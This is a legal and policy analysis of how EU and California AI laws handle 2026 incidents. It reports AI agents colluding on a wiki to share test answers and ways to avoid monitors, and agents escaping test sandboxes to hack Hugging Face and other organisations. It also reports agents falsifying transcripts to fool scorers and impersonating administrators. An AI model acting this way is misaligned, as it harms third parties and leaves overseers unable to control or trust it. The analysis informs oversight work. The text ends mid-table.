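Weapons have the best coverage. The EU's coverage is wider, since it includes accidents and has no casualty threshold, but both laws apply to the central case of a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. The scope of California's exclusion for public information could be disputed. The exclusion applies to a model that repeats a textbook, but probably not to one that spots and corrects a beginner's mistakes, because nobody can look up that kind of help.

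California's definition covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, which leaves out a large part of the problem. A criminal who supervises the model at every step could cause $2 billion of damage without meeting this part of the definition. Many real attacks fall somewhere between full supervision and none. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) describes an attack that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which a state-linked group split the work into innocent-looking tasks and had Anthropic's model, Claude, carry them out. People planned the operation, and the model did much of the work without being told its real purpose. It is unclear whether that counts as meaningful oversight. The EU's wording avoids this question because it covers models that make attacks easier, regardless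 of how much human oversight there is.

California's law covers loss of control through its third route to catastrophic risk, evading the control of a developer or user. Several AI agents did this in 2026, but they cheated on tests or broke into other organisations' computers, and such events fall far below the law's threshold of 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. A developer's framework must address the risk of a catastrophic escape but need not address minor ones, even though they are the best available evidence about that risk.

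The EU's phrase "reliably direct" is broad enough to include an agent that ignores its instructions even if staff can still switch it off. It is less clear whether the EU's rules apply before a model is released. The EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. Signatories of the Code accept that their risk management extends to development before release, but the Code is voluntary. California's definition is clearer because it explicitly includes risks from developing, storing and using a model.

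### Manipulation and automated AI research

California's law lists extortion and fraud among the routes to catastrophic risk, but not manipulation. Political persuasion is neither extortion nor fraud, so a model that changed the result of an election would not pose a catastrophic risk under the law, however many voters it misled. In the EU, manipulation is one of the four mandatory risks, and the Code mentions persuasion over many turns of conversation and influence that people can't reasonably detect.

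The EU definition is limited too, because it concerns large populations and powerful decision-makers. It doesn't obviously include a chatbot that draws one vulnerable user after another into a delusion. The Code lists public mental health as an example of other risks, so the developer must decide whether the problem is systemic.

Neither law treats automated AI research, the use of AI systems to develop better ones, as a risk in its own right. The Code lists the capability to automate AI research among its sources of risk, and its definition of loss of control mentions models that autonomously create or improve other models. A signatory therefore has to consider automated research as a possible cause of loss of control. California's nearest provision requires a framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

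Both approaches omit the risks of automated AI research that stays under human control. Developers already use their models for some of their research. If a developer's models did most of it and followed instructions throughout, the company might still produce new models faster than its own staff, let alone a regulator, could test them. It might also gain a lead that no competitor could close. The developer could treat the speed as a systemic risk under the EU's broad definition, but neither law specifically requires it to measure or report how much of its research is automated.

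### Thousands of agents on a German wiki

DseWiki is a largely dormant German-language wiki for software developers that anyone can edit. Between 11 May and 2 July 2026, AI agents used it as a message board. Researchers counted 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages and attributed them to 3,103 agents, according to a report by the Spanish news agency EFE in ABC Color. Other outlets give somewhat higher totals. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own but did not confirm the details.

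The agents were apparently trying to do well on a test. The news agency dpa-AFX reports in *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki* that the researchers found each agent had to look up information on the web over several rounds, with much less time from the second round onwards. Some agents received questions that others had already answered. The agents used the wiki to tell one another which questions might come next. They also looked for security weaknesses in the site, and some posed as one of its administrators under a nearly identical username.

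The real administrator deleted the agents' posts, but they wrote new ones faster than he could remove them. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that when the deletions began in June, one agent posted directions to a backup page. The activity stopped abruptly after addresses linked to OpenAI visited the site. The researchers took this as a sign that employees had noticed the agents and shut them down.

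The average agent made fewer than five edits to the wiki, and most of those edits would look trivial in isolation. No single agent was responsible for the outcome, but thousands of agents ended up with a shared store of answers and advice on avoiding human monitors. Developers rely on tests to assess almost every other risk, and if agents pass answers to one another, the results no longer show what each agent can do alone.

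These agents also had permission to use the web, unlike those that escaped a sealed test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July (Fortune, 2026). A rule that applied only once an agent crossed a technical barrier would have missed most of what happened on DseWiki.

### Who answers for harm that no single agent causes

The wiki case is easier for the law than it first appears because both the AI Act and SB 53 regulate models, and thousands of agents can be copies of one company's model. OpenAI is the developer of all the agents in this case, so it doesn't matter that no individual agent caused the harm. The Code lists collusion with other AI systems, conflict with them and interactions between them as possible sources of systemic risk, so a signatory must consider them when it assesses a risk such as loss of control. Under California's definition, a model only has to "materially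 contribute" to the harm.

The harm was small: a defaced website, an administrator's lost time and some unreliable test results. It falls far short of California's thresholds. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events. OpenAI sent the European Commission an incident report, which the Commission confirmed in September without saying when the report had arrived. It is less clear that the company had to send one. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, an article about a different incident, notes that the Act isn't entirely clear on how severe an incident must be to require a report.

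Agents from different developers are a harder problem. Each company assesses its own model and may find nothing wrong with it, because the harm arises only when the models interact. It may also be impossible to tell whose agents they are, and therefore who owed any legal duty. After the DseWiki report, volunteers looked for similar activity elsewhere and believed they had found it on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), much of this lacks independent confirmation, and the volunteers could not link the activity on most of these sites to any company.

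In January 2026, Fernández Ashman and her co-authors criticised the EU's draft guidance on serious incidents, arguing that it assumes one AI system, one occurrence and a simple causal link between the two. Their best example is the German fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to each other and prices rose without any explicit agreement. They also cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems wiped nearly a trillion dollars off market value within minutes. Neither example involves a frontier model, but both show that systems can cause serious harm together while each does roughly what its owner wanted.

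The Act's definition of a serious incident partly answers this. According to Latham & Watkins' summary, a failure can count even if it causes the harm only "indirectly". That can include a chain in which one system's error misleads another. The definition doesn't help much with the fuel prices, since there may be no malfunction to start the chain.

The guidance also covers less than the criticism suggests. The law firm Freshfields notes that the draft applies only to Article 73, which concerns "high-risk" AI systems in areas such as critical infrastructure. It doesn't address the separate duty of frontier model providers under Article 55. Better wording could help after a power grid failure, but it would not settle what OpenAI was required to do about DseWiki.

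The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) presented the guidance as a draft open to comments, ahead of rules then due to apply from August 2026. A later version may have answered the criticism by addressing interacting systems, but it would still give frontier providers no guidance unless the Commission also widened its scope.

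### Slow harm

Many small errors can add up to serious harm without a swarm or an incident. Fernández Ashman and her co-authors give the example of Pravda, a Russian network that fed pro-Kremlin stories into several AI models, which then repeated them as fact. Each false answer does very little damage, but a public that gets much of its news from chatbots could become widely misinformed.

California's law does not apply, because the harm neither comes from a single incident nor follows a route the law lists. The EU's might, because deliberate propaganda aimed at large populations is close to the Code's description of harmful manipulation, and the Act's definition of systemic risk allows for effects that build up. But a systemic risk must also be specific to high-impact capabilities, and a much weaker model would be just as likely to repeat planted stories. A developer could therefore argue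 that the risk comes from bad sources and wide use, and that Article 55 doesn't apply. Developers could make the same argument about over-reliance on chatbots and many other harms that depend more on how many people use a model than on how capable it is. The argument may not persuade the Commission, but it is strong enough to make the EU's coverage of slow harm narrow.

### Are these risks a job for other laws?

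One reply is that AI statutes should not cover all of this. Competition law deals with collusion and monopolies, labour law with the treatment of workers, and election law with campaigns and votes. A frontier AI law that covered everything might handle the urgent parts badly, and officials who understand pathogens are not necessarily good at market analysis.

Other areas of law can address some of these risks, at least partly. If algorithms push up the price of fuel, a competition authority is the natural body to investigate, although its case is harder to make if the sellers had no agreement. Legislators can adapt labour law to job losses without knowing how much computation went into a model.

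Concentration of power is the risk that AI lets a small group gain lasting control over a company, an economy or a state, because machines do work that used to require the cooperation of many people. Experts in the 2025 survey ranked it among the five risks with the most severe expected harm.

A developer could keep its best model to itself and use it to outperform firms in one industry after another. Competition law has an enforcer and heavy penalties, so it does well on two of the five questions, but its trigger is too narrow for this case. Authorities can act against a merger, a cartel or the abuse of a dominant position, while growing large through a better product is generally lawful. Nobody has to assess the risk beforehand, and by the time there is an abuse to investigate, the company may be far ahead.

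Suppose a government replaces officials with AI agents that will carry out any order. A competition authority would have no market to examine. Labour law may give the officials notice and compensation, but it doesn't preserve their ability to refuse an abusive order. Election law can help only at the next election, and only if that election is fair. Constitutional law is more likely to help, but courts depend on officials to carry out their rulings. SB 53 doesn't address this case, because its definition of catastrophic risk doesn't cover such a takeover and excludes risks from lawful federal activity.

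Other laws cover parts of the problem, mostly after someone has already gained power, but none requires a developer to check whether its model would make a takeover easier. The only text that names this risk is the EU Code, which is voluntary. Its signatories must consider concentration of power as a possible systemic risk. The Commission could argue that the Act itself requires this, because it refers to society as a whole, but the Commission has not done so and no court has adopted that reading.

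The Code contains one practical safeguard, in its security appendix. It defines "insider threats" to include senior management, and signatories must check training data for signs of tampering. These checks could catch an executive who secretly trained a model to favour his own instructions, but they would not stop a company whose leadership had openly agreed to train the model that way.

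## Incident reporting: the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

An incident-reporting rule requires a developer to tell the authorities when something goes wrong with one of its models. California and the EU both had such a rule in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for developers. California officials decided their rule did not apply. OpenAI notified the EU, but it is unclear whether the EU rule required this.

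### How the breach came to light

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack: GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran the agents in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents escaped, and OpenAI reported in August that they then ran code on Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. No injuries were reported.

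The best outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research work on its premises for six days. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many agents had impossible tasks. They looked for ways to fool the program that scored the test, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked.

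The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected it without OpenAI's help and disclosed it on 16 July. By then it had also told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, but it did not know who was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to investigate the agents' activity. On 20 July they linked the agents to the breach and told Hugging Face. They told the public the next day.

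For a week after the attack ended, the developer didn't know that its own models were behind it. California's deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so even the shortest deadline of that kind could not have required a report on the breach before 20 July.

### California's four kinds of incident

SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report must give the incident's date, a short description, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it was associated with internal use of the model, according to the statute's reporting section on Counsel Stack.

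The question about internal use shows that the legislature expected some incidents to involve unreleased models. Most of the five questions therefore have a satisfactory answer in this case. OpenAI is a frontier developer, its two models are presumably above the compute threshold, the Office of Emergency Services must review any report it receives from a developer, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty for a failure to report. The difficulty is the trigger. The statute recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

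| Kind of incident | Harm required | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, or changes to or removal of, a frontier model's weights | Death or bodily injury | No injury |
| A catastrophic risk that materialises | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | Far too small |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no injury |
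| A model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour | None, but the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The provision on loss of control fits the breach well, except that it requires a death or injury. If the same agents had broken into a hospital and a patient had been hurt as a result, OpenAI would have had to report it. Whether a patient is hurt depends largely on whose server the agents reach, so it is a poor measure of how badly the developer's controls failed.

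Deception is the only one of the four kinds of incident that requires no harm. The statute's exclusion for safety evaluations covers only deception, and only in an evaluation designed to bring it out. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so if the agents deceived OpenAI during it, the exclusion probably doesn't apply. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, however, reports that the statute expressly excludes the sort of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

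METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated to show a different command from the one they had run, because they wrongly assumed that the scoring program would read the transcripts. This looks like deception aimed at monitoring, but it is harder to say whether it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The falsification was small in scale, and the agents wanted a better test score. But hundreds of agents attacking a company together and tampering with their own records is fairly good evidence that a more damaging escape is possible.

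The state took the narrower view. At a State Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. METR published its evidence on the transcripts 16 days later, so the office may not have seen it before reaching its view. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

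The developer normally decides first whether an event qualifies for reporting, and it may be the only one who does. If it decides the event does not qualify, it sends no form, and the office has nothing to check unless the event becomes known some other way. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and its vetoed predecessor SB 1047, believes the earlier bill would have covered the breach. He is not a neutral judge of his own bill, but OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, has since also called for a stronger SB 53. California's reporting duty is binding, but its terms are so narrow that they excluded the most prominent AI incident of its first year.

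### A shorter deadline for the same definition

The New York and Illinois laws require reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. But neither law was in force in 2026, and both use essentially the same definition of a critical safety incident as California. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concludes that none of the escapes so far has clearly met that definition.

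Even if the definition had covered the breach, the shorter 72-hour deadline would have made no difference, because OpenAI told the public roughly a day after it made the connection. A short deadline is useful mainly for events that a company would prefer to keep quiet, and the definition excludes most of those too.

### The EU's list of harms

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, providers must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these harms:

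- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Hugging Face breach doesn't clearly fit any of these categories. Many developers rely on Hugging Face, but it isn't obviously critical infrastructure, and the attack did not shut it down. A fundamental-rights case would be easier to make if the agents had exposed a lot of personal data. Harm to property is the closest fit, but it depends on whether copied code and cleanup costs count as "serious" harm. Fischer and Presta report that the definition arguably doesn't cover the attack. Lawyers also dispute whether the Act applies to a model that is still in testing.

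Two other documents fill part of the hole, though neither is binding. The Commission's guidelines for providers of general-purpose models treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The Code of Practice does the same and sets deadlines, which run from the day the provider learns that its model was involved:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
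| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

OpenAI has signed the Code. If the breach counts as serious, the company's first report was due by 25 July, five days after its staff made the connection.

On 31 July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had just disclosed similar incidents, had both informed the Commission before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI therefore gave notice by 21 July at the latest, before the Commission could fine anyone.

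In September a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report in a later case, known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. OpenAI may have had no duty to file one. The Act's wording leaves developers a lot of room to decide whether they must report, so the EU duty is also binding but narrow.

### A request for information or an investigation?

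The EU's next legal step was a request for information under Article 91 of the Act. Several outlets reported in mid-October that the Commission had opened an investigation into Anthropic and OpenAI, including Punto Informatico in *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Fischer and Presta also call it an investigation.

The AI Office uses requests of this kind before any formal proceedings, according to the legal publisher Mondaq. A request can require a provider to produce documents and other information that show whether it complies with the Act. A provider that ignores a request or gives misleading answers faces the same maximum fine as one that neglects its safety duties. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

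The AI Office sent its first requests in late August. One set went to the developers of some of the most advanced models and concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models on the market. Another set, about training data and copyright, went to more than 30 companies. According to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, the requests reported in October also covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring. They may therefore have been the August requests, which had attracted little attention until then. By October, the Commission had found no breach of the Act and imposed no sanction.

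The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November, this time specifically about the incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, described the questions to Portuguese journalists a few days later. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. Virkkunen said that the first steps are always requests for information and that the Commission could also open investigations, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The questions are therefore best described as requests for information. On 24 November, Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, still described the Commission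 as questioning the two companies.

Virkkunen also said that the companies must always report incidents, so she evidently thinks the Act covers events like the Hugging Face breach. No court has tested that view. Her other remarks raise doubts about how well the duty works in practice. She said the Commission had received reports but had no overall picture, and that it had learned of some incidents from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes seemed unaware of what their agents were doing.

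### Near misses before the attack

The breach was not the first sign of trouble at OpenAI. Its staff noticed three related problems in the weeks before the attack, and each appears to have been a near miss:

- Around 26 May, an internal team observed agents sharing messages and using the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents' activity. The staff on call traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test did not need to stop.
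- On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service at administrator level. They took the service offline and added new restrictions.

OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, four days before the attack. It acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. The leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood the significance of the agents' messages to one another.

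No law required OpenAI to report any of this. In September 2026, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, made seven recommendations, the first of which was to extend mandatory reporting to near misses. Before the breach, Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* had already defined an incident as an event that caused harm or could have.

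Suppose near misses had been reportable under the deadlines that the state laws use, counted from the day staff noticed each problem:

| Problem noticed | Due within 72 hours | Due within 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | 29 May | 10 June |
| 27 June | 30 June | 12 July |
| 5 July | 8 July | 20 July |

Under a 72-hour deadline, all three reports would have reached the authorities before the attack began on 11 July. Under a 15-day deadline, the second would have been due during the attack and the third on the day OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible. The 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois would therefore be much more useful for near misses than for the breach itself.

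These reports might well not have prevented anything. An official would have had to read them, understand them and persuade OpenAI to act within a few days. The duty to report might have had more effect inside the company, where somebody would have had to decide whether each event was reportable and sign a statement about it. That would have been difficult without asking what the agents were writing to one another.

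### GovAI's other six recommendations

GovAI also recommends that reporting rules cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. OpenAI did not intend to release the research model responsible for most of the attack, so a duty that begins at release would never have applied to it. California's reporting form already allows for internal use, so the state would mainly have to change the harm requirement. In the EU, legislators would also have to settle the dispute about testing.

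The brief also calls for independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. METR's inquiry was independent in that METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. But OpenAI decided what the researchers could look at. They agreed not to cover OpenAI's response to the incident or its plans to prevent another, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. They therefore did not examine why OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July, which may well be the most useful question for preventing a repeat.

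METR has since argued for deeper inquiries. According to The Decoder, it wants independent researchers to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. METR admits this could take weeks or months. A narrower first report could give the public the basic facts sooner.

GovAI's fourth recommendation is more reliable attribution, meaning more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose, and OpenAI did not realise from Hugging Face's announcement that the agents were its own. The companies found out only when they compared evidence on 20 July. In California, victims and other members of the public can file reports through the portal on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Cal OES must review reports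 from developers but may ignore those from the public, and a victim who can't name the developer has little to put in a report.

GovAI also proposes specifying what data developers must preserve. Investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts from this incident only because OpenAI had kept and shared them. A small fraction of the relevant activity was still missing, and the agents had falsified some of what remained. SB 53's reporting section does not require developers to keep any particular records. A developer that deleted its logs every week could fully comply with it and be unable to reconstruct an incident like this one.

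The sixth recommendation is to pilot a safe harbour, which would protect a company from some legal consequences if it reports early and candidly. California exempts the reports from its public records law but doesn't offer companies immunity. The Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, and the reporting section doesn't bar the Attorney General from using them in a lawsuit.

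Finally, GovAI wants developers to plan how to fix what went wrong, authorities to check that they have done so, and the rest of the industry to learn from it. OpenAI has published a plan with new security controls, more monitoring and changes to training. No reporting law requires an authority to verify that OpenAI carries it out, although the Commission has asked what the companies changed. Other developers could read OpenAI's report because the company chose to publish it. If OpenAI had sent a confidential report to California instead, they would have learned at most what appears in the state's annual summary, which begins in 2027 and must be anonymised.

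### Would wider triggers backfire?

Reporting duties can be too broad. In its report on the breach, OpenAI describes reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended, as a common problem in training and testing. If every attempt counted as a near miss, a single experiment could generate hundreds of reports, and officials would have to pick out the important one. The AI Office has too few staff to read them all carefully. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety in spring 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that it was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies.

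The number of reports depends on which incidents legislators require companies to report. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its models had entered other organisations' systems, or about one in every 47,000 runs. A duty to report such cases would produce a manageable number of reports. Near misses must be more common, but a trigger such as unauthorised internet access or administrator control would have produced only a few reports from OpenAI between May and July, if the company could group related events. Legislators could also require a one-page report for a near miss and a full account for a breach.

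The other worry is that companies would be less candid if any admission could lead to a fine. OpenAI's voluntary report runs to more than 30 pages and includes several facts that embarrass the company. With fines possible, lawyers would have good reason to cut such a report to the legal minimum, which in California is "a short and plain statement". Staff might also become more careful about what they write down when something odd happens.

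There is some evidence that relying on voluntary openness can also influence what investigators write. METR's investigators write that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected judgement calls they made while drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions, but investigators who depend on an invitation have a reason to be gentle that those with a legal right of access would not have. Voluntary openness is also unreliable. According to Fischer and Presta, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

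A safe harbour addresses the candour problem more directly than a narrow trigger, because it reduces the penalty for reporting but keeps the duty to report. It would have to be fairly limited, though. California's Attorney General has announced an investigation into the OpenAI breach, and a safe harbour generous enough to make a company report what its staff saw in May might also protect it from the consequences of doing too little about it by July.

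## Testing and internal use before release: the breaches during cybersecurity evaluations

The Hugging Face breach happened during a test of unreleased and unguarded models, and in the following months other developers and evaluators disclosed similar breaches. Most duties in frontier AI law begin only when a developer puts a model on the market.

### One evaluator, four developers

After OpenAI's announcement of 21 July 2026, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs for signs that its model, Claude, had reached the internet. It began on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests the same day, and by the next day had found three incidents across six runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that all three involved test environments run by Irregular, a security-testing company. Claude was told that it was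 in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, it did have access and broke into the systems of three real organisations. In the worst case, it reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

The earliest incidents dated from April, and nobody at Anthropic or Irregular noticed them for about three months. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed either. Anthropic notified them on 27 July and told the public three days later.

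Anthropic later counted a fourth incident, in an environment built by the same partner. It then searched a larger set of records and found nothing else as serious. The first stage of this search flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude itself then reviewed. This is one reason to want the outside review that Anthropic was arranging with METR.

Meta disclosed an incident the week after Anthropic did. According to the trade site ComplexDiscovery, Irregular's spokesperson attributed it to the same problem with the test environment, and OpenAI reported a separate incident in an Irregular environment on 4 August. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that Irregular also ran the May evaluation in which Google's Gemini hacked three companies. That case was the last to become public, in September.

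Irregular's work therefore connects incidents at four of the largest developers. Irregular describes its own review in *Addressing Recent Incidents* and has said that it is strengthening its security. But no authority was in a position to spot the connection early. Each frontier AI law imposes duties on developers individually, and none requires anyone to track the suppliers they share.

Government evaluators have had the same trouble. On 28 July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine hacking test, and contained the incident within about an hour. In ten of the test's 122 runs, an agent had acted without permission against real people or organisations. That rate, about one run in twelve, isn't comparable with the one in 23,500 from Anthropic's first review, because AISI's comes from a single test that went wrong and Anthropic's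 from a very large number of tests, most of which apparently did not.

### The Trajectory Labs experiment

The Irregular cases involved tests of hacking ability, where a developer might expect trouble. In October 2026, Trajectory Labs, a small AI safety company, was instead testing whether agents would break rules when they faced an impossible task. It told the agents to find the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and never to give up.

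On 20 October about 40 agents began looking for a way into the website of Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the mathematics benchmark. Epoch noticed the activity and set up a channel for the agents to write to its staff. It received 487 messages in three hours, some from agents posing as Epoch employees, according to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*. Trajectory found out from the agents' transcripts and told Epoch the next morning.

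The two organisations agreed to continue the tests on a copy of the site. On 23 October some of the agents worked out that it was a copy and went back to the real one. Epoch then consented to further experiments, starting on 26 October, knowing that the agents would have internet access. Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that Trajectory suspended all its safety tests on 2 November. Both organisations published accounts later that month.

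Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* says that the agents accessed no private data. Trajectory identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch did not independently verify this. If the identification is right, Google had released the model a week before the first incident, so a rule that begins at release would have covered the model. The rule still would have placed no obligations on Trajectory, because Trajectory didn't develop the model.

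### Why duties usually begin at release

The EU's AI Act borrows much of its structure from product-safety law, which regulates goods when a company puts them on the market. A release is a convenient trigger for regulation because it has a date, identifies a responsible company, and more or less fixes which version of the model a regulator should examine. A developer may train dozens of experimental versions and abandon most of them, so requiring documents for each would mostly create paperwork. Legislators also worry about burdening research.

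This assumes that software in a laboratory can't hurt anyone outside it, which is roughly true of an unfinished spreadsheet program but not of an agent whose task is to break into computers and whose test environment turns out to be connected to the internet.

Testing can be more dangerous than release, because developers often run the model without the safeguards they add for customers. Anthropic believes the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what Claude did in these tests. Claude may therefore have been more dangerous to the owner of a badly protected server in April than after its release, although far fewer legal duties apply to a model before release.

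Several cybersecurity specialists told Axios at a conference in August that agents escaping their test environments was nothing new (*AI agents have a history of escaping tests*, 2026). They were more surprised that the developers noticed the escapes so late and lacked the controls to see them happening.

### The EU's research exclusion and the dispute over it

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes from its scope the research, testing and development of AI systems or models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. Other EU law still applies to that activity. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions".

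The Commission therefore has to explain how the Act could apply to an agent that escapes from a test. One Commission official believes the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. This interpretation fits the apparent purpose of the exclusion, which is to exempt work for as long as it remains research. Article 55 also gives it some support, because it requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use.

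The Act's wording gives more support to the opposing view. "Placing on the market" means supplying a model for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. An agent that breaks into a company in Lyon has affected that company, but its developer has not supplied anything. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so Article 55 may not cover an experimental model at all.

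The exception for real-world testing helps the Commission less than it appears to. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. A company that believes its test is sealed off isn't running a trial of that kind. A court may well also hesitate to read the definition broadly when the Commission wants to fine the company.

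The exclusion covers activity before a model's release, so a developer can hardly rely on it when testing a model it already sells. Anthropic's first three incidents involved three Claude models: Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. For the first two, coverage depends on whether Anthropic had placed them on the EU market by the day of each run. The exclusion seems likely to cover the internal research model. It also seems likely to cover the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

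No court has ruled on any of this. Even if the official is right, the Act would apply to an unreleased model only once its containment failed, which is too late to impose a duty to contain it properly.

### What California learns about internal use

Internal use is a developer's own use of its model in testing, research or everyday work. California's SB 53 is the first American law to deal with it. The law requires a large developer's framework to cover internal use and to explain how the company reviews its risk assessments before deciding to release a model "or use it extensively internally". This review requirement is the closest the law comes to a checkpoint before a company's own staff start relying on a new model.

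The developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do this every three months unless it notifies the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. On the default schedule, a company subject to the law from January 2026 would have sent three summaries by early October.

The statute sets no minimum length or level of detail for the summaries. It doesn't list the tests that an assessment must include or require the developer to attach the assessment itself. A single page reporting that the company had assessed the risk and found it to be low would probably comply. The summaries also cover only catastrophic risk, so a developer could leave out three break-ins at small companies unless it thought they were evidence that a much larger disaster was possible.

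The office can do little with the summaries it receives. It must keep them confidential and limit access to staff who need to know, and the public records law does not apply to them. The statute requires the office to review incident reports from developers, but not these summaries, and it gives the office no power to demand the full assessment, inspect the model or order a change. The Attorney General can seek a penalty if a large developer fails to send a compliant summary or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, but proving that a statement was false would require knowing what the summary left out.

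Confidentiality has a purpose, because an honest assessment might describe weaknesses that a thief or a hostile government could use. But it also means outsiders can't tell whether the summaries are any good, or whether they have arrived.

Under SB 53, a developer does not "deploy" a model by giving it to a third party mainly for evaluation. Giving Claude to Irregular therefore did not trigger the disclosures that the law requires at deployment.

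New York's law largely repeats California's provisions on internal use, but the New York office that receives the summaries could presumably make rules on what they must contain, a power California's office lacks. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice commit to more than either state requires. Besides managing risk during development, they give the AI Office a detailed report on each model around the time of its release. If a company never releases its best model, that report may never be due.

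| Instrument | Duty before release | What officials receive | Grade in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
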